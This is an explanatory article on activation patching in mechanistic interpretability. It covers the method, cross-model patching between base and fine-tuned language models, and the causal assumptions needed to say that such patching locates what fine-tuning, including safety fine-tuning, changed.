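# Activation patching in fine-tuned models: what causal interventions can locate when many components change at once

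## How activation patching works and what fine-tuning changes

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network twice, copies an internal value (an activation) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the part that produced the activation helps cause the output. The method, also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis, is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the spread of such causal methods to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues gave causal importance scores to individual neurons and attention heads.

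Most activation patching studies run one network on different inputs. Researchers have since also used the method to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a specialist or an assistant. These comparisons give both versions of the model the same input, but fine-tuning has often changed nearly all of the model's components. Researchers still disagree about how much patching can locate when so many components change at once.

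### Components and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream carries each layer's output to later layers but does no computing itself.

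Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. If x is the stream entering a GPT-2 layer with heads h₁ to h₁₂, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the layer computes

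x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ on. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention layer's output is exactly a sum of one term per head, so a researcher can replace the output of one head without replacing the others. This is harder to see in textbook descriptions, which usually join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can patch separately, such as a head, an MLP block, or a single neuron. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across its 12 layers.

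### One patching experiment

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences of one pattern. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct completion is Mary, the name that is not repeated. The model prefers the unrepeated name in 99.3% of cases, and the paper traces most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook, repeats part of the analysis on eight prompts using activation patching.

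The experiment uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary" and is otherwise identical, which changes the right answer to John. The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the other name. It averages 3.55 on the clean prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. On the corrupted prompts it averages exactly the negative, −3.55, because the eight prompts form pairs in which each is the corrupted version of the other.

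The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores (caches) all its activations. A second run, on the corrupted prompt, gives the baseline score. The third run also starts from the corrupted prompt, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, the researcher overwrites its activation with the stored clean value. Everything before that point stays as it was, and everything after it recomputes from the altered stream. The clean run is here the donor, the run that supplies the activation, and the corrupted run is the recipient. The effect of the patch is

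(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration. A patch that brought the logit difference from −3.55 up to 0 would have an effect of 3.55 / 7.10, or one half.

In the notebook, patching the whole residual stream one layer and one position at a time gave unusually sharp results. In the early layers, only the position of the second name matters. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final word, "to", and stays there. Patching single heads then picked out a handful in the early, middle and late layers. Nanda cautions in *Attribution Patching* that such results show where information about the second name travels, but not what the model does with it on the way.

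Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between donor and recipient, a limit that will matter a good deal when the comparison is between two models. GPT-2 must also work out that a name should come next, but it does so identically for both prompts, so patching doesn't detect the components responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian would locate where the model represents the language, while using activations from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles the landmark. The researcher's choice of contrast therefore determines what the experiment tests, assuming that nothing else differs between the two inputs.

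The choice of score also needs care. Components add to the stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the stream, so each component contributes a roughly fixed amount to a logit difference. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

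### Denoising and noising

The experiment above, called denoising, restores a clean value in a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted value into a clean run and sees whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation was necessary.

Denoising and noising measure different things, as a small example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply clean values. Denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the output. If instead either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the output, and noising A does nothing because B still supplies a clean value. Real transformers contain both arrangements. Some heads depend on earlier heads, and some backup heads take over when a researcher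 disables the usual ones. A component's measured effect can thus depend partly on the state of the rest of the model, and that part is the interaction effect.

### Same prompt, two models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave the language model LLaMA-7B short texts about objects in seven boxes and asked what a particular box contained. It answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which did not involve boxes, reached 82%. Corrupting the prompt could not show where the improvement came from, so the researchers ran the base model and a fine-tuned version on the same text and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

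Cross-model patching can copy activations from the fine-tuned model's run (the donor) into the base model's run (the recipient). The resulting hybrid run combines the base model's weights with some activations that those weights did not produce. This direction corresponds to denoising, since we can use it to test which activations suffice to transfer the improvement to the base model. Copying base activations into the fine-tuned model would correspond to noising.

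Two quantities describe the outcome. The lift is the difference in score between the fine-tuned model and its base, here 82 − 66 = 16 percentage points. The recovery is the share of the lift that returns in the hybrid run:

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

It is the same fraction as in the two-prompt experiment, with the base model in the place of the corrupted run.

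In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) trained all the weights of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. Training raised the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer from −6.767 to −1.458 nats (units of natural logarithm). This is an increase of 5.309 nats, or roughly two-hundredfold in probability per token. Patching five MLP blocks, out of a total of 408 attention heads and MLP blocks, recovered 4.975 nats, or 94% of the increase.

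That figure is easy to overinterpret. About 55% of the lift came from the token that marks the end of the answer, so much of what Asiaee's training improved, on this score, was predicting where the answer ends. Recovery can also fall outside the range of 0 to 100%, so it is not a share of a fixed total. The sixteen best-ranked components together gave 107%, which means that the hybrid scored better than the fine-tuned model itself. When Asiaee chose the five components whose activations had changed the most, recovery was −71%, which means that the patch made the base model worse, so a large change in an activation is a poor guide to its causal importance.

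### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training that produced the base model, on a smaller set of prompts with reference answers. It adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns from people's comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with higher scores. In another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model is trained directly on pairs of compared answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

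Nothing in either procedure limits changes to the relevant part of the network. Training calculates, for all weights at once, the small changes that would improve the result. Nearly every weight has some influence on the output, so nearly every weight is assigned a change. Full fine-tuning allows all weights to change, so it applies all of these changes.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while preference training and other reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted with a different test for change and found 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning.

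Part of the gap comes from rounding. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format, BF16, which loses changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 needs to move by about 0.00008 before the stored number changes, and one step of reinforcement learning typically moves it by a few millionths. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives this explanation for why weights appear unchanged, and cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the effect disappears when training runs entirely in 32-bit numbers. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes how an update can change nearly every weight at full precision even when few of the stored weights change.

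Where the changes fall matters more for patching than the dispute over percentages. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every weight matrix, in similar proportions, and almost none in the small normalisation layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports more concentration, with most updates in the middle layers after both kinds of training. But a component contains many weights, so it can change even if most of them don't. In one 8-billion-parameter model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged but still altered about 1.5 billion. It is fair to say that supervised fine-tuning changes almost every parameter, though this overstates the effect of preference training, at least in stored weights. For both, it seems reasonable to work on the assumption that almost every component changes.

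Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each selected matrix W, and adds their product to W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. At this rank, the product BA can change W along only eight directions, but it generally alters every entry of W, and developers often attach adapters to every layer. Of the two arithmetic models that Prakash and colleagues studied, one used a LoRA adapter and the other used full fine-tuning, and both reached 82%.

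### Safety fine-tuning and the problem of many changes

Safety fine-tuning uses these same procedures to make a model refuse harmful requests and produce less toxic text. The training examples may be model refusals, or pairs of answers in which the harmless one is labeled as better. Good results on a set of test prompts don't show how the fine-tuned model arrives at a refusal. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a refusal depends on some internal concept of toxicity or on a superficial cue, such as the mention of a demographic group. A refusal based on the concept would be much more likely to carry over to untested requests. Telling the two apart requires examining the model's internals, and cross-model patching is an obvious candidate for doing so.

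The base and fine-tuned runs differ far more than the two John and Mary runs, in which the same weights processed prompts that differed by one word. Here the prompt is identical, but almost every component has changed. A late MLP block in the fine-tuned model produces a different activation partly because its own weights changed and partly because its inputs come from earlier components whose weights also changed. Patching that activation carries over both differences together. Asiaee proves that if fine-tuning changed only a few components, patching those few would reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly. Full fine-tuning rarely meets that condition, so it is unclear what patching one component shows.

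## What it means for only the target to change

Activation patching appeals to researchers because it seems to change only the target, so they can attribute any change in the output to that target. But "only the target changes" can mean several things, and a patch between two models satisfies some of these meanings and not others. Theories of causation provide terms for distinguishing them.

### A network as a structural causal model

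A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the equation for a variable Xᵢ as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, or parents, and Uᵢ for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The sign := gives the equation a direction. The parents determine Xᵢ, and changing Xᵢ by hand does nothing to the parents.

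Judea Pearl's do-operator describes such interventions. Writing do(X = x) means deleting the equation for X, fixing X at the value x, and leaving every other equation unchanged. Fixing a value is different from observing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer and the chance of a storm. A low reading is therefore evidence of a coming storm, unless someone produced it by pushing the needle down. In symbols, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm).

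A hard intervention, like the one here, fixes a variable at a constant. A soft intervention changes how the variable is determined, but the variable still depends on its causes. For example, giving people random sums on top of their wages is a soft intervention on income, because their income still depends on their wages. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, discuss what each kind can contribute to discovering causal structure.

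Neural networks fit this framework unusually well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations, and Y is the output. The weights determine the functions. The input is the only thing that comes from outside, since nothing in the computation is random. A transformer is a much longer list of the same kind, with an equation for every attention head and MLP block. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the general theory and point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

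Activation patching is a hard intervention that sets one variable to a constant taken from the donor run. Fine-tuning is a soft intervention on nearly all the variables at once. Each head still takes its input from the residual stream, but it now computes a slightly different function of that input.

### Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Interventionism, the view of causation most closely associated with the philosopher James Woodward, holds roughly that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use this view to explain why patching is better evidence than reading information out of a network's activations. An activation can carry information that the network never uses.

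Woodward sets four conditions for what counts as an intervention. They are easiest to see in a drug trial, where doctors give patients a drug to find out whether it speeds recovery.

- The doctors' decision must be the only thing that determines who takes the drug.
- Their decision must not affect recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. A placebo effect breaks this condition.
- Nothing that influences their decision may affect recovery by another route. Doctors who favor healthier patients break this one.
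- Other causes of recovery must keep their values, except those through which the drug itself acts.

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. The notion matters in debates about mechanisms because changing what a whole mechanism does generally means changing some of its parts too. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* appeals to fat-handed interventions to explain how wholes and parts are related without supposing that one causes the other. Fine-tuning is similar, because training a model to refuse more often necessarily changes some of its components.

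Woodward's conditions also assume some modularity, meaning that an intervention can change one causal relationship without disrupting the rest. Philosophers disagree about whether all causal systems are modular. A neural network is modular, at least while it runs, because a program can replace one head's output and keep the same weights everywhere else.

A patch therefore seems to meet all four conditions if the variable of interest is the activation itself. But researchers usually care about a property that the activation carries, such as which name came second or what safety training added. A single activation can carry many properties, and overwriting it changes all of them. So a patch can be a surgical intervention on the activation but a fat-handed one on the property.

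### Four assumptions

It helps to separate four things that a researcher might assume when attributing the effect of a patch to its target:

1. The patch sets exactly the chosen activation and rewrites no other equation.
2. Donor and recipient differ only in the property under study (matched contrast).
3. The component's measured effect stays the same when other components change (carry-over).
4. The patched network is in a state that it could reach on ordinary inputs (realistic state).

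Correct code guarantees the first of these, whether the comparison is between two prompts or two models. In that sense, only the target changes. The other three are claims about the network and the comparison, and each can be false even when the code is correct.

Carry-over is an assumption because a causal effect is always relative to a background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the effect of moving X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as

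effect = Y under do(X = x) in B − Y under do(X = x′) in B

If the equations are linear, so that the causes add up, the effect of X does not depend on B. Otherwise it can depend on the values of the other causes, and transformers are far from linear. A researcher who uses a head's measured effect in the base model to predict its effect in the fine-tuned model assumes that the change of background makes little difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, lists this among the field's open problems, noting that an intervention that steers one model on a task may fail in another model or setting.

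The realistic-state assumption corresponds to a dispute about which interventions are legitimate. On one view, we can imagine setting a variable to any value and work out the consequences from the remaining equations. On another, the intervention must also be possible in some substantive sense. The Encyclopedia's test case is the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Perhaps no physical process could move the moon without also affecting the tides in some other way. Woodward still accepts the causal claim, because we can use Newtonian theory to reliably predict what would happen if only the moon moved.

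Patching can set an activation to any vector of the right length, and the later layers will compute an output from it. That output correctly shows what those layers do from the patched state. But it may be a poor guide to how the model normally works if no ordinary input produces that state, and the risk is greater when the vector comes from a model with different weights.

### Two prompts and two models

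Two prompts can be designed to form a nearly matched contrast. Millière and Buckner use "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is", which differ only in the country. Because the same weights process both prompts, every difference between the two runs, at any layer, comes from that one word.

The match is never perfect, since France and Germany differ in more than their capitals, and carelessly chosen pairs can be much worse. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns tests of reasoning, gives the example of a puzzle variant that tests a new spatial relation but also swaps the objects, rearranges them and changes their number. Any of these changes could then explain a different answer. The paper recommends keeping each change as local as possible and stating what it alters and what it preserves. Researchers can usually follow this advice with prompts, because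 they can rewrite them.

There is no comparable way to rewrite a fine-tuned model. A toy example shows the difficulty. It has two components, A and B, and B's activation is the output.

Base model: A = x, B = 2A

Fine-tuned model: A = x + 1, B = 3A

On the input x = 1, the base model outputs 2 and the fine-tuned model outputs 6, so the lift is 4. Patching B's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model gives 6, a recovery of 100%. That recovery reflects changes in both A and B. If we gave the base model B's new equation and left A alone, the output would be only 3. The remaining 3 points of the lift depend on the change in A, which also affects B's patched activation. This can't happen when patching between two prompts in the same model, because A and B keep the same equations in both runs.

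Carry-over fails in the same example. Changing A from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the base model's output but 3 to the fine-tuned model's, because B multiplies A by a different number in each. This problem arises with only two components, and a real model has hundreds.

Training also changes several properties at once. The biomedical training in *Specialist Mediators* also taught the model where an answer ends. Safety fine-tuning may teach a model a chat format and a tone along with refusal. Patching between the fine-tuned model and its base compares everything that training changed.

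A cross-model patch still shows exactly what the base model would output if the patched activation took its fine-tuned value. Stronger conclusions, such as that the patched component is where the model learned to refuse, require the matched contrast.

### If training changed only a few mechanisms

The problem would be much smaller if fine-tuning changed only a few equations. Causal inference has a well-known hypothesis of this form, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. In Schölkopf and colleagues' version, small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way". They derive it from the principle that the mechanisms of a causal system are autonomous modules, so changing one doesn't change the others.

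Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude A affects average temperature T, and the joint distribution P(A, T) may differ between the countries because their stations stand at different heights. If we factor it in the causal direction, as P(A)P(T | A), most of the difference is in P(A), because the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both countries. If we factor it as P(T)P(A | T), both terms change. The same difference can therefore look sparse or widespread depending on how we divide up the system. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) had already stated that changes are expected to be small only "in the right representation".

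*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, when the hypothesis holds, a score based on counting the mechanisms that change between environments can recover the entire causal structure with high probability. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) argues that a model built from causal modules needs only a few of them adapted when conditions change, while other models need to be fine-tuned as a whole.

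Suppose fine-tuning had changed only three heads. Every other component would then compute the same function in both models, so any difference in its activation would come from those three. Patching the three heads into the base model would therefore reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly, and their effects could not be confused with those of other changes.

There are at least two reasons not to assume this. First, the hypothesis concerns changes in the processes that generate data, while fine-tuning is an optimization procedure that adjusts all trainable weights together. Second, heads and MLP blocks are convenient places to intervene, but they may not be the right units. They may divide the network's computation as unhelpfully as P(T)P(A | T) factors the joint distribution of A and T. Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights and found changes in nearly every matrix, which is evidence against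 sparsity at the level of components.

A weaker version is harder to dismiss. Training could change every component slightly while only a few of the changes matter for a given behavior. Counting altered weights can't show whether this is true, because the answer depends on what the changes do. The weaker version also lacks the exact guarantee, since many small changes can add up.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

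Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers in the field mostly leave their identification assumptions unstated. These are the assumptions that, together with the evidence, rule out rival answers to a causal question. Econometricians routinely state what they must assume to infer an effect from a correlation, and Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same.

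One coder assessed each of ten papers, which were chosen to cover several methods rather than at random. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None ran a test that could have falsified an assumption, though three offered a partial sensitivity analysis. Five presented a validation score, such as the size of an effect, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what would justify that, and another three did this in part. The two that did not were about how such scores fail.

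In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no dedicated section. They found that either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation score for an argument about identification, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. The coders often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions had a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract can hardly show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The smaller audit searched the main texts, but it used one coder and a handpicked sample. Lin and Liu say that neither gives a reliable estimate for the field. They are also a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, whom they fault for not engaging with an objection published a year after the paper. Still,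 it seems plausible that papers rarely state their assumptions explicitly. Activation patching did best of the methods in the larger audit. Only two of its seven papers made the substitution on the stricter count, which Lin and Liu credit to earlier work on how patching can mislead.

For patching, they list three assumptions. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, patching must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the score must reflect the property of interest. The second overlaps with the realistic-state assumption. The list doesn't include a matched contrast, perhaps because it was written for studies of a single model. A paper on fine-tuning could state all three assumptions without mentioning that its donor and recipient have different weights.

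Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish. They sort claims by Pearl's ladder of causation, whose three rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about particular cases. In their worked example, if changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, the researcher may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

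In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. They mapped common verbs such as "encodes" onto the ladder, so the figure depends partly on how literally one reads those verbs. They attribute the problem more to the field's young terminology than to unreliable findings.

Their claim that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable seems too strong for activations, though. Counterfactuals are usually hard to verify because nobody can rerun history with the same unexplained factors. A network has no such factors apart from its input, so we can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the result. Verification is still hard when the counterfactual is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, because we need to know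 which activations represent that recognition.

### Sampling error

A recovery figure may also be partly luck, because researchers test a limited number of prompts, often look at the results as they come in, and may stop when the number looks good. Asiaee's certified interventional fidelity addresses this by treating the figure as an estimate of an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions, so the claim is specific to that mix of prompts and patches.

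For recovery, the method first restricts each result to the range from 0 to 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, that takes 738 tests. It takes about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. A researcher who wants to check the results after every test and stop at will needs a wider margin, which after 738 tests is about 0.11 in the simplest version. A more refined version, which exploits low variance in the results, cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. On handwritten digits and the Mary and John task, the method also showed that some apparent differences between interpretability methods had no statistical support.

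This is useful, but restricting recovery to between 0 and 1 hides suspicious results in model comparisons. It records every patch that makes the base model worse as a 0, and every patch that overshoots the fine-tuned model as a 1. Recoveries of −71% and 107%, like those in *Specialist Mediators*, should make a researcher suspicious. More importantly, a narrow margin doesn't show whether the contrast was matched. In the toy example, even a million repetitions would only confirm that patching B recovers the whole lift.

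### Tests and declarations

The best reply to the calls for disclosure is that stating an assumption doesn't make it true. A paper can list carry-over as an assumption in a numbered section and still be wrong about it. Readers have more reason to believe a paper that leaves the assumption unstated but shows that the effect survives on new prompts, in other models and with other components altered. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate. Their leading examples of progress also support the reply, because experiments exposed the faulty assumptions in earlier work.

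*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) presents a demanding test of whether a model's explanation of its own answer depends on a particular internal signal about a cue in the prompt. One intervention erases the signal, and another replaces it with the value it takes when the same prompt contains a different cue. For each intervention, the paper predicts the direction in which the explanation should shift. Neither has an adjustable strength, so the experimenter can't increase it until an effect appears, and the replacement value is always one the model produced naturally.

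Neel Nanda and colleagues defend a more pragmatic position, that interpretability should be judged by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. That seems right, but it supports using harder tests as much as it supports making assumptions explicit. The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, since Lin and Liu also propose that authors test a core assumption, or at least say what finding would count against it.

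In fine-tuned models, researchers can test carry-over by repeating a patch while other components are in different states, and they can check whether a patched activation resembles ordinary ones. Matched contrast is harder to test because patching between the same two models cannot separate refusal from everything else that training changed. A researcher could train a third model from the same base, in the same way and format but on examples without refusals, and see how much of the effect also appears there. The comparison would be imperfect because the third model's weights would differ in their own way, but it would reveal effects unrelated to safety.

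## The case that patching still locates what fine-tuning changed

Cross-model patching can be informative even when training changes every component, if only a few of the changes matter for a given behavior. There is a good case that this often happens. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fine-tuned models keep most of what they learned in pretraining, and more recent experiments have restored most of a model's improvement with a handful of patches.

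### The same circuit, improved

Before patching between models, Prakash and colleagues studied how LLaMA-7B identifies what a box contains. They patched in activations from prompts with different boxes and objects, and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group gathers information about the sentence that mentions the box. The second detects the object's position in the text, and the third passes this position to the last word of the prompt. The fourth group, the Value Fetcher heads, retrieves the object at that position.

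To check that these heads were enough, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. In the base model, the 72 heads still scored 66%, the same as the full model. In the two arithmetic models, the same heads scored 73% and 72%, more than the full base model but less than the 82% of the full arithmetic models. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. Fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72.

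The researchers then copied activations from each arithmetic model into the base model, one group of heads at a time. Patching the Value Fetcher heads alone raised the base model's accuracy to about 100% of the fine-tuned model's. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy a good deal. The patches could have failed if training had led the arithmetic models to encode positions and objects in ways that the base model's later layers couldn't use.

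This is good evidence that the whole improvement passes through the Value Fetcher heads, but weaker evidence that training made the improvement there. These heads come last in the circuit, so their activations reflect any better information from earlier heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the gain comes both from the added heads and from better encoding in the old ones. They also caution that they studied one task in three fine-tuned models, which is too little to show that the pattern is typical.

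### Thin wrappers and surviving mechanisms

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion without patching between models. They used small transformers whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a model mostly to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting the a's as before and adding one.

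The model seems to have done roughly that. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons made it count a's again and perform worse at the new task. A linear readout could still recover the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is a small transformation of its result, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

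They also tried to remove an ability by training models to write children's stories with plot twists and then fine-tuning them to avoid twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again. Two of the fine-tuned models started this last stage with twists in 12% of their stories, as did a control model that had never learned to write them. After 300 steps, the two models had reached 69% and 81%, and the control had reached 44%. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without removing it.

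Image classifiers show the same persistence. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks on photographs in ten categories, 60% of which had an added small box whose location indicated the category. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 photographs without boxes. At a low learning rate, the fine-tuned network classified 76% of ordinary photographs correctly, but its reliance on the box had hardly weakened. When the researchers kept the box and replaced the photograph with one from another category, the network still chose the category that the box indicated 90% of the time.

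However, both studies found that higher learning rates can change the underlying mechanism. Lubana and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the mechanism when every pretraining image had contained a box, because the network had learned nothing else to build on. A surviving mechanism also doesn't imply that the new behavior sits in a few components. Only the wrapper experiments directly support that claim, and they used very small models.

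Even if the same components stay involved, the connections between them may change. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits during fine-tuning on three mathematical tasks. The connections in a circuit changed two to three times as much as the list of components. Patching a component's output doesn't separate these two kinds of change.

### If only some components changed

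*Specialist Mediators* presents the case for patching as a set of mathematical results and then tests it on language models. The first result is the exact one mentioned earlier, which applies when fine-tuning changed only some set T of components.

To prove this, we patch the output of every component in T and go through the network's computations in an order where each comes after those it depends on. If the first computation is in T, the patch gives it its fine-tuned value. If it isn't, it applies an unchanged equation to the same prompt, so it produces that value anyway. The same reasoning applies to each later computation, because everything it depends on already has its fine-tuned value. The output is one of these computations, so the hybrid run gives exactly the fine-tuned model's output.

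This holds for every input, no matter how strongly the components interact. The hybrid also reproduces the fine-tuned model's behavior on unrelated tasks, including any harm that training did to its performance on them.

The theorem requires a patch after every changed computation, and a small error in placement can leave recovery incomplete. In one of Asiaee's synthetic tests, training had changed only three heads of a small transformer. Each head was patched before its final output matrix, which training had also changed, and recovery was only 71%. Recovery was 100% in a simpler linear model with the patches in the right places.

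### If every component changed

After full fine-tuning, the exact result would require patching every component, which locates nothing. Asiaee therefore gives an approximation for patching a smaller set. Let Δᵢ be the difference between component i's fine-tuned and base activations, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, meaning how quickly the score rises as the activation moves in each direction. Patching k components then changes the base model's score by

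g₁·Δ₁ + g₂·Δ₂ + … + gₖ·Δₖ + R

where R is an error term whose size is at most

½ · H · (‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖² + … + ‖Δₖ‖²)

Here H is the greatest curvature of the score on the straight path from the base activations to the fine-tuned ones.

If fine-tuning moves activations only slightly, the error from adding up their contributions is small compared with the sum. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, a × b, and both are 1 in the base model. If fine-tuning raises each to 1.1, the sum is 0.2 and the true gain is 0.21. If it raises each to 3, the sum is 4 and the true gain is 8. Half of that gain comes from the two changes acting together, which neither gradient measures.

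Adding up single-component scores can give the wrong total effect even without curvature. Take a chain u → v → z in which each variable copies the one before it and z is the score. All three are 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. Patching u alone raises z by 1, because v copies u. Patching v alone also raises z by 1. The two scores sum to 2 because they count the same effect twice. Patching both raises z by only 1, because the patch on v overwrites the value v copied from u.

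The gradients in the formula avoid this mistake because they depend on which other components the researcher patches. When u and v are both patched, the gradient for u is 0 and the gradient for v is 1. But the researcher must choose the set before computing these gradients. Asiaee therefore uses single-component scores only to rank the candidates, then patches the top-ranked ones together and measures the result. The recovery figures for five or sixteen components are direct measurements, so double counting can't inflate them, though it can still lead to a poor choice of components.

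### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows which components carry a skill in a real language model, so Asiaee first tested patching on a model where the answer was known. Asiaee trained a small transformer with 16 heads to read a label from three positions in a sequence, then fine-tuned only three heads in a copy, using data in which the label had moved to three other positions. The test checked whether patching could identify those three heads.

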